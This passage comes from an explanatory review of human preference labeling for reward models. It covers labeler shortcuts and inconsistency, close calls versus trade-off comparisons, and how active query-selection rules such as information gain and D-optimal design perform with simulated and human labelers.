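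Chatbot use would also be harder to detect in comparisons. Among researchers who caught it, an AI-like writing style and unusually fast answers were tied as the most common signs. A comparison answered with a click contains no writing to examine, and a labeler can avoid answering too fast by waiting a minute, which is one of several reasons to be careful with response times.

High agreement among labelers wouldn't be reassuring either. In *Automated Concept Discovery*, three AI models agreed with each other about 80% of the time, but with people only about 70%. Labelers who all consulted chatbots might therefore look unusually reliable, but their labels would carry the chatbots' biases. In *PRIMEAPE*, AI judges chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% of comparisons, even when the order was swapped, and whichever came second in 4.2%. Many also favored answers from models related to themselves.

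### Close calls

Shortcuts don't always lead to mistakes, so finding out where labelers go wrong requires knowing the right answer. Simulated robots are useful for this because a program can score every movement they make.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with human labelers. In one, people watched pairs of 1.5-second video clips and chose the clip in which a robot did better at turning a dial, hammering a nail or walking. They could skip a pair if they couldn't tell. The clips in a pair differed in total reward by 10, 100 or 300 points for the dial and the hammer, and by 1, 10 or 30 for walking. Labelers judged 20 pairs at each gap across three random seeds. As the gap grew, they skipped fewer pairs, and more of their answers matched the true reward.

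The other experiment compared two ways of choosing which pairs to show. OPRL, an earlier method, trains several reward models and picks the pairs on which their predictions differ most. CLARIFY first uses earlier answers to build a map of the clips, placing clips that labelers could tell apart far from each other and clips they couldn't close together. It then favors pairs at distances where clear answers are common, and applies OPRL's rule to the pairs that remain. On the walking task, labelers gave 100 answers per run, with three runs for each method.

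| Average over three runs | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that labelers could tell apart | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87.1% | 66.7% |
| Reward earned by the robot after training | 421 | 266 |

A smaller test, with 20 labels per run on all three tasks, also found that CLARIFY's pairs were clearer and got more accurate answers.

If the accuracy figures cover only the pairs that labelers answered, 100 of OPRL's pairs would produce about 36 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, while 100 of CLARIFY's would produce about 55 correct and 8 wrong. So people made more than twice as many mistakes when the learner chose pairs by disagreement alone, as OPRL does. Accuracy varied a good deal between runs, with standard deviations of 9 percentage points for CLARIFY and 5 for OPRL, but the 20-point difference is large.

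This is direct evidence that people can do badly on the pairs that a selection rule favors. It is poor evidence of satisficing, because the paper's authors did the labeling themselves, knew the tasks well and had good reason to try. The most likely explanation for their errors is that the clips were hard to tell apart, which is what the Bradley-Terry model assumes. They also had a stake in the outcome, and an independent team might have found a smaller difference.

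Two clips in the walking task can earn almost the same reward because they are nearly identical, or because one robot is steadier and the other is faster. The instructions told labelers to choose the steadier robot, then the one that moved faster or more smoothly if both were equally steady, and then the more upright one. A labeler could therefore follow the instructions, choose the steadier robot over the faster one, and still disagree with the reward formula. Mu and colleagues didn't separate near-identical pairs from these trade-off pairs, so some of the errors they recorded may come from labelers who followed the instructions correctly.

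Chatbot answers have no true score, so researchers usually check whether labelers agree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, agreement on the raw labels was 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 22% of pairs averaged out to no preference, as when two labelers slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second. Another third of pairs averaged out to a slight preference. Strong preferences were much better supported, and 93.4% of them occurred with a gap of three or four points between the two answers' helpfulness scores.

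Labelers agree less on close calls, but partly by definition. Wang and colleagues measured the strength of a preference by averaging the labelers' answers, and opposing answers average out to a weak preference. Survey research on difficulty can have the same circularity. Close calls also weren't always arbitrary, since labelers consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

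### Trade-offs and heavy reading

There is much less evidence on trade-off pairs for AI outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues found one labeler who gave 90 and then 59 to the same reply, in which a chatbot agreed to change the subject during a conversation about slavery. A labeler could see that reply as tactful or evasive. A trade-off should produce this kind of instability, but the labeler was scoring a single reply rather than comparing two. The experiments with phone plans and other goods are still better evidence on trade-offs, because the researchers measured how hard each choice was before anyone made it.

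There are more clues about evaluation load, though each is hard to interpret. One comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that made equivalent requests in different words, and counted how often the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

- For two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, this happened 5.0% of the time.
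- For two questions about how to reverse-engineer an app, it happened 22.2% of the time.
- For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's controls, it happened 24.2% of the time. One person rated them 100 and 0.

Few people know what manipulating a reactor's boron levels would do, so the pattern is consistent with labelers doing worse when they lack expertise. But the Goldman Sachs questions were rated only 6.2 on average, and when nearly everyone rates a prompt close to zero, the ratings can't differ much. The app questions averaged about 49, in the middle of the scale, where a 30-point swing is much easier.

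Comparisons between experts and hired labelers raise a similar problem. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite an early project on training language models in which the researchers agreed with freelancers from the data vendor Scale AI on 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarization task. The labelers were choosing the best of four texts, so chance would give about 25%. The researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on a small subset of the tasks. The labelers' lower agreement with the researchers could come from less expertise, less effort, or a different idea of what the researchers wanted.

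Estimates of noise in whole datasets are no more specific. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software that flagged 3.6% of labels as suspicious in HelpSteer, a forerunner of the dataset described above, 39% in an Anthropic dataset and 48% in SHP. Pan and colleagues state that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, but these totals can't show it. The software flags labels that look unlikely given the rest of the data, and these can include unusual but sincere opinions. If every flagged label were an error, SHP's labels would be only slightly more accurate than chance.

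Small gaps in reward are the only one of the three sources of difficulty that researchers have measured against known right answers. Proper tests of the other two would hold the gap in quality fixed. A test of evaluation load would then make the answers longer or more technical, and a test of trade-offs would vary in how many respects each answer is better.

### Erratic answers to easy questions

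Some of the most inconsistent labels come from items that aren't hard. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same person gave similar items scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms (35.7%). This wasn't confined to a few people, since the median labeler was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

Neither overall rate is a clean measure of error. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 44 had the same prompt, response and model. An appendix to the paper gives a far higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts. But PRISM labelers scored several chatbots' answers to each prompt, so many of those pairs may contain a good answer and a bad one. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in harmfulness, so careful people should often have rated them differently.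 A stricter count for those four pairs includes only cases where someone rated the more harmful prompt as less harmful by more than 15 points, which happened 7.9% of the time.

The 44 exact repeats in PRISM are more informative, because the researchers' classification of them depended heavily on what the prompt was about.

| Prompt | Cases | No preference | Formed on the spot | Confusion or carelessness | Genuine but unsettled |
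|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics and politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests to write something | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first row includes the greeting that got scores of 10, 50 and 100. The second includes an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, which one person scored 89 and then 15. If labelers took shortcuts only because items were hard, these scores should have been among the most stable.

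Three things limit what this result can show. People often type "Hello" and get the same reply, whereas a chatbot rarely gives exactly the same answer twice to a hard question, so greetings had more chances to appear among the repeats. PRISM also showed people up to four answers at once, so the score for a greeting may have depended on the answers shown beside it. Finally, the researchers considered the prompt's content when classifying each case, which makes the split in the table look neater than it might otherwise.

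Krosnick's theory can also explain careless answers to easy questions, since few people would be motivated to think hard about which of two chatbot greetings is better. If trivial comparisons reduce motivation and difficult ones demand more effort, labelers could take shortcuts on both and give their best answers on comparisons of moderate difficulty. Answers would then not simply get worse as comparisons get harder.

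Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms labelers changed the majority's judgment of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so their answers didn't just add random noise that would cancel out.

Part of the 18.6% may have little to do with inconsistency. In the appendix, the researchers simulated panels of five labelers. 17 verdicts flipped when they drew the panels from only the more consistent half of labelers instead of from everyone, and 11 flipped when they drew from only the less consistent half, so some verdicts evidently change whenever the pool changes. The inconsistency score is also a rough measure. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A careful labeler who distinguishes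 mild privacy violations from severe ones would get a higher inconsistency score than someone who rates them all alike.

Lazy labelers don't seem to explain the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues write that inconsistency persisted among labelers who passed attention checks and who rated unambiguous items consistently. Education, age, politics and psychological measures predicted almost none of the inconsistency. In their statistical model for PluriHarms, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation in the inconsistency score, and differences between labelers for only about a tenth. This suggests that the items matter more than the people, although a theme would also score higher if its prompts varied more in severity.

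Passing an attention check doesn't rule out satisficing, either. These checks test for strong satisficing by catching people who aren't reading, but a labeler who reads both answers and settles for the first acceptable judgment will pass.

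## Which comparisons teach a reward model most, and are they hard?

Careless answers do the most harm on the comparisons a reward model would learn most from. Selection rules are meant to find those comparisons, but two common rules give their highest score to a comparison between two identical options, which would teach the model nothing. Better rules avoid this mistake but still favor some questions that people find hard.

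### Rules that consider only the learner's uncertainty

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) imagine a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. At first, every speed between 0 and 10 meters per second is equally likely to be the ideal one. The robot can show the owner two movements and ask which is better.

The robot starts with many hypotheses about the reward, such as "the ideal speed is 3". Under each hypothesis, the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability p that the owner will choose the first movement. The average of these probabilities, p̄, is the robot's overall prediction. After each answer, the robot gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it.

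The simplest rule, predictive entropy, picks the pair whose answer the learner is least able to predict. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It equals 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.29 bits when p is 0.95, and 0 when the answer is certain.

Volume removal aims to rule out as many hypotheses as possible with each answer. The owner picks the first movement with probability p̄, which removes a share 1 − p̄ of the hypotheses' total weight, and the second with probability 1 − p̄, which removes a share p̄. The expected share removed is therefore 2p̄(1 − p̄). Like entropy, this is largest when p̄ is 0.5, so the two rules rank every pair in the same order when questions have two options.

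A comparison between two identical movements gets the highest possible score, because p is 0.5 under every hypothesis. Bıyık and colleagues proved this for volume removal with any number of options K. The score can't exceed 1 − 1/K, and K copies of the same option reach that limit. But the answer to such a question doesn't change the learner's beliefs, because every hypothesis loses the same share of its weight.

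In practice, volume removal often works reasonably well because the search fails to find its best-scoring question. The score has many local peaks, so the search can stop at a lower-scoring question that happens to be more useful. But the questions can still be very hard. The household robot might ask whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, a question that splits the range in half but that hardly anyone could answer.

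### Subtracting the labeler's uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing questions by information gain instead. It can be written as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

Information gain = H(p̄) − the average of H(p) over the hypotheses

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the labeler will say. The second is the labeler's uncertainty, averaged over what the labeler might want. A question scores high if the learner can't predict the answer but the labeler could answer easily. Two identical options score 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible value.

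Suppose the robot's owner prefers whichever speed is closer to their ideal. Asking them to choose between 2 and 8 meters per second then tests whether their ideal is above or below 5, and so does asking about 4.9 and 5.1. Predictive entropy scores the two questions equally. But an owner whose ideal speed is 3 could choose more easily between 2 and 8 than between 4.9 and 5.1, so the wider pair has a much higher information gain.

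A simpler case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the learner thinks the first option is equally likely to be better or worse than the second by exactly d units of reward. The learner's prediction is 50–50, so the first term is 1 bit, and the information gain is 1 − H(σ(βd)).

| βd | Chance that the labeler picks the better option | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.007 bits |
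| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 bits |

The learner is equally unsure about the answer in all three rows, but the last question teaches about 100 times as much as the first.

A related rule, ensemble disagreement, picks the pair on which several reward models disagree most. OPRL uses this rule, and its pairs drew many wrong answers in the CLARIFY experiment. Two identical options produce zero disagreement because every model predicts 50%. When the models' predictions are fairly close together, information gain is roughly proportional to their variance divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is their mean, so the two rules often favor similar pairs.

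One possible reason people found OPRL's pairs hard is that the reward models misjudged how large the differences between clips were. Two models can make confident, opposite predictions about clips that a person can barely tell apart. Information gain has the same weakness, because it calculates the labeler's uncertainty from a formula rather than measuring it. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person answering.

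### Testing the easier questions

Bıyık and colleagues first compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car driving near another car, a robot tossing an object into a basket, and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task, they created 100 simulated users with random preferences and chose questions from a pool of 500,000. They tracked how closely the learned preferences matched the true ones.

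Information gain learned faster in all four tasks. Its questions also drew fewer wrong answers, especially early on, when a mistake can send the learner in the wrong direction. However, it produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing questions at random, so part of its advantage comes from volume removal being unusually bad. (It stayed ahead when users could also answer "about equal".)

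The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. Participants first ranked the task's features, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one.

After every question, participants rated how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart. In all three tasks, they found the information gain questions easier than the volume removal questions. Volume removal also produced more pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was statistically significant in the driving and tossing tasks. In those two tasks, participants also watched the best movement according to each learned reward, and on average they preferred the movement based on the reward learned through information gain.

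These results are good evidence that a learner can ask easier questions without learning more slowly. They are weaker evidence about mistakes, because the participants' true preferences were unknown, so their wrong answers couldn't be counted. The simulated users' mistakes could be counted, but those users followed the Bradley-Terry model, so a question was hard for them only if the options were close in value.

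Bıyık and colleagues also let the learner subtract a penalty from each question's information gain. They proved that the learner should stop asking once every remaining question's penalty exceeds its expected information gain, because further answers can only reduce what later questions are expected to teach. In one simulation, they gave questions a smaller penalty if the options differed mainly in a single feature, because people might find these easier to interpret. This in effect penalizes trade-off pairs, which information gain alone does not do.

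Later papers applied information gain in other settings. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, combined it with human demonstrations. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, used it to choose several questions at once. Those questions must also differ from each other, because two similar questions teach little more than one. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends information gain to neural-network reward models.

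### Why trade-off pairs are informative

Many reward models treat the reward as a weighted sum of features. For a chatbot, two of the features might be accuracy and brevity, and the learner has to find out how much weight each deserves. Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much one comparison contributes to this, for labelers with a β of 1. With β included, it is:

Information = β²p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ

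Here Δφ is the list of differences between the two options, one for each feature, and p is the chance that the labeler picks the first option. The product ΔφΔφᵀ is a matrix, a square table that shows which weights, or combinations of weights, the answer gives information about. The full expression is called Fisher information, and it is large when the options differ greatly and the labeler is about equally likely to pick either one.

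D-optimal design chooses the set of comparisons for which the sum of these matrices has the largest determinant. Roughly, this makes the range of plausible weights as small as possible. Each comparison informs the learner about only one combination of weights, so the set has to be varied. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies the method to language reward models and likewise looks for pairs that differ in many ways and whose answers aren't nearly certain in advance.

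For example, suppose a labeler gives accuracy and brevity a weight of 1 each, and β is 1. The last column of the table is the sum of the information about the two weights.

| Pair | First answer's advantage in accuracy | First answer's advantage in brevity | Chance of choosing it | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical | 0.147 | −0.147 | 50% | 0.01 |
| Trade-off | 1.47 | −1.47 | 50% | 1.08 |
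| Clearly better | 1.47 | 1.47 | 95% | 0.21 |

The trade-off pair provides about five times as much information as the clear pair, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and only 0.0475 at 95%. It provides 100 times as much as the near-identical pair, because its differences are ten times larger and the formula squares them.

Almost everyone prefers an answer that is both more accurate and more concise, so choosing it reveals little about a person's priorities. Choosing between a thorough answer and a brief one with a few mistakes reveals much more. Labelers also split evenly on near-identical pairs, but those choices reveal almost nothing.

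Information gain favors questions that the labeler can answer confidently, while Fisher information is highest when the labeler is torn. The two measures suit different stages of learning. Early on, it's unclear whether the labeler cares more about accuracy or brevity, and a pair that trades one for the other can settle that even if a strong preference makes the choice easy. Later, the goal is to estimate exactly how much accuracy makes up for a given loss of brevity, and only choices near that balance help.

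The household robot has the same problem. Once it knows that the ideal speed is between 4 and 5 meters per second, it has to split the range at 4.5, and making the options more different no longer makes the question easy. If it asks about 1.5 and 7.5, which look completely different, an owner whose ideal speed is 4.2 would find one movement 2.7 too slow and the other 3.3 too fast, and might struggle to say which is worse.

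Zhao and Jun argue that D-optimal design wastes questions if the goal is to get every pair in the right order. Suppose the learner estimates the gap between one pair of options at 3, give or take 2, and the gap between another pair at 0.2, give or take 1. The first estimate is less precise, but the order of that pair is almost certain, while the order of the second pair is still unclear. Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error, which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second, so the learner asks about the second.

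Zhao and Jun analyze a case in which their rule needs far fewer labels than one that looks only at margins of error. The case has d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except for one with a much smaller gap, ε. The number of labels needed grows like d/ε² under the margin-only rule and like d + 1/ε² under theirs. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

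Their rule favors near-ties, and among them it ranks a balanced trade-off above a near-identical pair, as D-optimal design does. If every difference between two options shrinks to a tenth, the estimated gap and the margin of error both shrink to a tenth, and so does the score.

This partly supports the claim that informative comparisons tend to be hard. Many trade-off pairs are both informative and hard, particularly late in learning, but near-identical pairs are hard and teach the learner almost nothing. Shubatt and Yang's experiments suggest that closeness in value doesn't fully explain why people find trade-offs hard, and none of these formulas accounts for the additional difficulty.

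### How many shortcuts can a trade-off pair survive?

Satisficing can be added to the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that labelers answer some comparisons properly and the rest by shortcut:

P = (1 − s)σ(βΔ) + s·b

P is the probability that the labeler picks the first-named option, Δ is that option's reward advantage, s is the satisficing rate, and b is the probability that a labeler using the shortcut picks the first-named option. For a coin toss, b is 0.5. For a labeler who always picks the longer answer, b is 1 if the first-named answer is longer and 0 if it isn't.

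The information an answer carries about Δ is the squared slope of P with respect to Δ, divided by P(1 − P). At an exact tie with b = 0.5, shortcuts leave P at 0.5 but reduce the slope from β/4 to (1 − s)β/4. If the learner knows s, the information is therefore multiplied by (1 − s)². Answers keep 64% of their information when labelers take shortcuts on a fifth of such pairs, and 25% when they do so on half.

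The trade-off pair started out about five times as informative as the clear pair. It remains more informative than a clear pair answered without shortcuts until (1 − s)² × 0.25 falls to 0.0475, at s ≈ 0.56. It remains more informative than a carefully answered near-identical pair until s reaches 0.9. So labelers could answer trade-off pairs much worse than the others and still teach the learner more with them.

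Shortcuts also remove a larger share of the information from clear pairs. When s is 0.2, the clear pair keeps only about 25% of its information, compared with 64% for the trade-off pair. A clear pair is informative mainly because wrong answers to it are rare, and a few careless answers can obscure that.

The result is similar for information gain. In the earlier example with two hypotheses and a βd of 3, answering half the comparisons by coin toss reduces the gain from 0.72 bits to about 0.15, which is still about 20 times the gain from a carefully answered question with a βd of 0.2.

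Nobody seems to have measured s separately for trade-off pairs of AI outputs. The consistency check in *PARIKSHA* suggested that people guessed at random on at most about a fifth of comparisons, well below 0.56. But that figure is an average over easy and hard pairs, and the check wouldn't detect a labeler who always picked the longer answer.

The calculation also assumes that the learner accounts for the shortcuts. Suppose a labeler is indifferent between two answers but takes a shortcut half the time, and the shortcut picks the longer answer 90% of the time. The longer answer then wins 70% of comparisons. A learner given s and b can correct for this, but one that uses the standard formula will score the longer answer about 0.85 units higher.

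A labeler can also take a shortcut on a trade-off pair by considering only one feature. Someone who looks only at length will answer quickly and consistently, but their answers don't show how they would weigh length against accuracy. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) handles this by giving each feature its own β, which is zero if the labeler ignores the feature. Information gain then favors pairs that differ in the features the labeler is expected to consider.

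Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people give ambiguous, low-confidence answers when two items are entirely dissimilar as well as when they are nearly identical. They build this into their model of the labeler before calculating information gain. If they are right, the best trade-off pairs differ enough to matter but are similar enough for people to compare.

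### When the difference is hidden

Comparisons that take a lot of work to evaluate create another problem for selection rules. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". In the second kind, one option is much better, but it takes work to notice why. Labelers may split evenly on both kinds.

Xing models this by letting β vary between comparisons, depending on how much attention the labeler pays. On a close pair, the information in an answer is roughly proportional to β², so halving β cuts it by about three quarters. If β is zero, the answer is a coin toss and contains no information about the reward, so an even split is a poor sign that a question is worth asking.

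Xing also calculates the minimum number of answers needed to tell which option is better. For a gap of 3 units and an acceptable error rate of 5%, one answer is enough when β is 1, but it takes at least 37 when β is 0.1. If labelers pay no attention to the difference, no number of answers is enough.

This could trap a learner that selects questions by predictive entropy. Suppose labelers keep splitting evenly on the two rental contracts because nobody reads as far as the clause about roof repairs. The learner's predictions stay close to even odds, so it keeps asking about similar contracts. Selecting by information gain would avoid this only if the learner used a low β for those pairs, and most learners use the same β for every pair. Xing concludes that choosing questions well can't make up for labelers' inattention.

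In the formulas, how informative a comparison is doesn't depend on how long it takes to read. But Xing argues that some of the most important differences between AI outputs are hidden, as when an answer is fluent but subtly misleading. A comparison with a hidden difference could teach a reward model a lot if the labeler examined it properly, but almost nothing otherwise.

### Can a learner avoid hard questions altogether?

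Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Bıyık and colleagues. They study a learner that observes a person's yes-or-no decisions, such as a doctor's decisions about whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The learner has to infer how the doctor weighs the harm of treating a healthy patient against that of failing to treat a sick one.

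Laidlaw and Russell show that a doctor who decides optimally will treat everyone whose probability of a heart attack is at or above some threshold c. A lower threshold means the doctor is more worried about missing a heart attack. The learner's task is to find c. Patients who are certainly healthy or certainly ill don't help, because a doctor with a threshold of 20% and one with a threshold of 60% would make the same decision about them. The two doctors would differ only on patients whose probability is at least 20% but below 60%.

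They prove that the learner can find c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after observing log(2/δ)/(p_c ε) decisions, where p_c measures how common patients near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738 decisions. They also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

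If every case is clear-cut, p_c is zero, and no amount of data will help. For any ε below a quarter, whatever method the learner uses will be off by at least ε at least half the time for some value of c.

The result also covers a doctor who considers only some of the evidence, such as blood pressure and heart rate, though the learner can then find c only under some technical conditions. If the learner is told which evidence the doctor uses, it needs no more decisions than before. Otherwise, the number needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. This doctor resembles a labeler who always relies on the same few cues, but not one who pays less attention as cases get harder.

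In an appendix on their apparent conflict with Bıyık and colleagues, Laidlaw and Russell agree that decisions near the threshold are probably the hardest for people. But a learner that never sees such decisions can't determine someone's preferences exactly, so there is a trade-off between asking easy questions and learning precisely what people want.

That seems right, but how useful hard questions are in practice depends on how well people answer them. Laidlaw and Russell's doctor applies the threshold without random mistakes, even to a patient who is only just above it. Someone that consistent could also reliably choose between 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second, and the robot would learn a full bit from the answer. A Bradley-Terry labeler would be close to guessing on the same question.

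Under the Bradley-Terry model, a learner can also learn something about the strength of a preference from clear pairs, without asking about close ones. Labelers sometimes pick the worse option in a clear pair, and they do so less often when the gap between the options is larger. Satisficing makes this error rate misleading. If labelers toss a coin on 10% of comparisons, they will pick the worse option about 5% of the time even when the gap is enormous. A learner that doesn't know about the coin tosses will then estimate the gap at about 2.9 units, however large it really is.

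## Does choosing informative comparisons still pay when people answer them?

Researchers mostly test selection rules on simulated labelers, which are programs that answer using the true reward and make mistakes only as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If real people make more mistakes than that on hard comparisons, a rule that favors hard comparisons should lose some of its advantage over random selection when people do the labeling.

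Checking whether choosing informative comparisons still helps when people answer them requires results for both the selection rule and random choice, each with simulated labelers and with people. The human experiments on CLARIFY and on information gain can't answer this question because both compared one selection rule with another, not with random choice.

### Weak gains without human error

Rules for selecting informative comparisons often help less than expected, even when no person is involved. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, using comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Their system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and selected those on which the predictions of three reward models differed most. To check whether this helped, they repeated the training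 with random pairs, using 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

Choosing comparisons by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022) say in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that it helped on about three quarters of the tasks. Labeler error can't explain the failures, because the labels in this test came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher reward.

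Christiano and colleagues also used human labels, but always with disagreement-based selection. On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's, except on one task where they did better. In the games, about 40% fewer labels from the program often produced similar results. With human labels, the system never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. The Q*bert result fits the idea that people struggle with hard comparisons, but because people never labeled random pairs, it can't show whether selection made the problem worse.

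Zhou and Bıyık's *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compared choosing questions by information gain with choosing them at random on 12 simulated robotics tasks. Each run used 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The simulated labelers followed the Bradley-Terry model and made mistakes on roughly 5–15% of pairs, depending on the task. Zhou and Bıyık tested five ways of estimating the reward model's uncertainty and scored each by how well the model predicted new preferences throughout training.

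| How the learner estimated its uncertainty | Average advantage of information gain over random choice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Training five separate models | 0.12 | Yes |
| Fitting a bell curve around one trained model | 0.04 | Yes |
| Sampling many versions of the model's last layer | 0.03 | Yes |
| Zhou and Bıyık's method, which tracks 200 combinations of the model's weights | 0.01 | No |
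| Switching off parts of the model at random | −0.02 | No |

Information gain was the best rule overall, followed by disagreement and then predictive entropy. Sampling the last layer no longer beat random choice when the rule was disagreement or entropy. A good rule can therefore help when labelers behave as the formula assumes, but the benefit depends heavily on how well the learner estimates its own uncertainty.

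Uncertainty sampling, which asks about the pair whose estimated rewards are closest, can do much worse. In *Just Sort It!*, Maystre and Grossglauser (2017) tested a simplified version on 6,120 animated GIFs, ranked by how well they express happiness. After a million comparisons, its ranking error was more than five times that of choosing pairs at random. The GIFs came from a real website, but the answers were simulated using a Bradley-Terry model fitted to its users' choices, so satisficing did not cause this result.

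Uncertainty sampling can waste questions on pairs that are nearly equal. If two GIFs differ by 0.02 units of reward and β is 1, viewers will pick the better one 50.5% of the time, and a majority vote would need about 27,000 answers to have a 95% chance of ordering just that pair correctly. In Zhao and Jun's experiments with simulated labels, uncertainty sampling also kept choosing pairs with small gaps and left many easy pairs unsettled. But in Maystre and Grossglauser's simulation with 200 items, it did almost as well as information gain.

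Selection rules that don't favor close pairs can also fall short. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. AI judges supplied all the labels. The selection rule first picked the prompts on which the chatbot's answers were least predictable, then kept the pairs of answers with the largest estimated difference in reward. The baseline used random pairs.

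The rule brought no consistent gain. For one small chatbot, it did about as well as random choice with a strong reward model as judge, and worse with GPT-5-mini as judge. It also made each round of training take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that chatbots gain so much knowledge from their initial training that random pairs are enough to train them further. The rule did help in one case, where a small model sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs but stayed stable when trained on selected ones.

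Gains can be weak even without human error. But this experiment provides little evidence about hard comparisons, because pairs with a large reward gap should be easy to judge if the estimates are right. Answers to these comparisons may also provide little information. If the estimated gap is three units and β is 1, the learner already predicts the answer with 95% confidence, so the answer can provide at most 0.29 bits on average. The experiment also tested only one rule and models with up to 7 billion parameters, so results might differ for other rules or larger models.

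### What happens with human labels

Zhou and Bıyık come closest to providing all four results. When they replaced the simulated labels with crowdworkers' labels from an earlier project, none of the five methods did better with active selection than with random choice. Information gain lost the advantage it had with simulated labels, which matches the prediction.

Zhou and Bıyık offer a different explanation: the labels came from many people, who probably had different preferences. Suppose half the labelers want a fast robot and half want a steady one. They will agree when one robot is both faster and steadier, but split evenly when one is faster and the other steadier. An active learner often selects these trade-off pairs, so mixed preferences, like satisficing, could hurt it more than they hurt random selection.

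None of the methods predicted the crowd's preferences well, even with random questions. Any benefit from a better selection rule would therefore have been hard to detect, which makes the result weaker evidence for either explanation.

Gleave and Irving found no benefit from active selection in a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their learner repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one that looked most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried uncertainty sampling and two rules based on an ensemble of reward models. Over five runs, none made the learner significantly more accurate than random choice did.

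They suspect that uncertainty sampling picked comparisons that people answer almost at random. This is close to the hypothesis about hard questions, although answers could also look random because careful people disagree about which summary is better. The ensemble rules should have avoided the problem by separating the learner's uncertainty from the labelers' randomness, but they failed too.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the people with a model trained on all the human labels, so they knew the exact probability of each answer. The ensemble's disagreement correlated only weakly with its prediction errors (at most 0.36), so the learner would have struggled to find useful questions whoever answered them. Gleave and Irving think the reward models were too similar because they all started from the same language model.

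Other results go against the prediction. Zhao and Jun tested their rule, which favors pairs whose order is still unclear, on Anthropic's public dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept a language model fixed and trained only a simple scoring layer on top of it, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, training on pairs chosen by their rule predicted held-out human judgments more accurately than training on pairs chosen at random or by four other rules. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but eventually came close to their rule's accuracy.

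*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two human preference datasets. The method selects comparisons on which the reward model is uncertain, but it also spreads them across varied prompts. Some of the reduction may come from that variety, so the result doesn't show that people answered the uncertain comparisons well.

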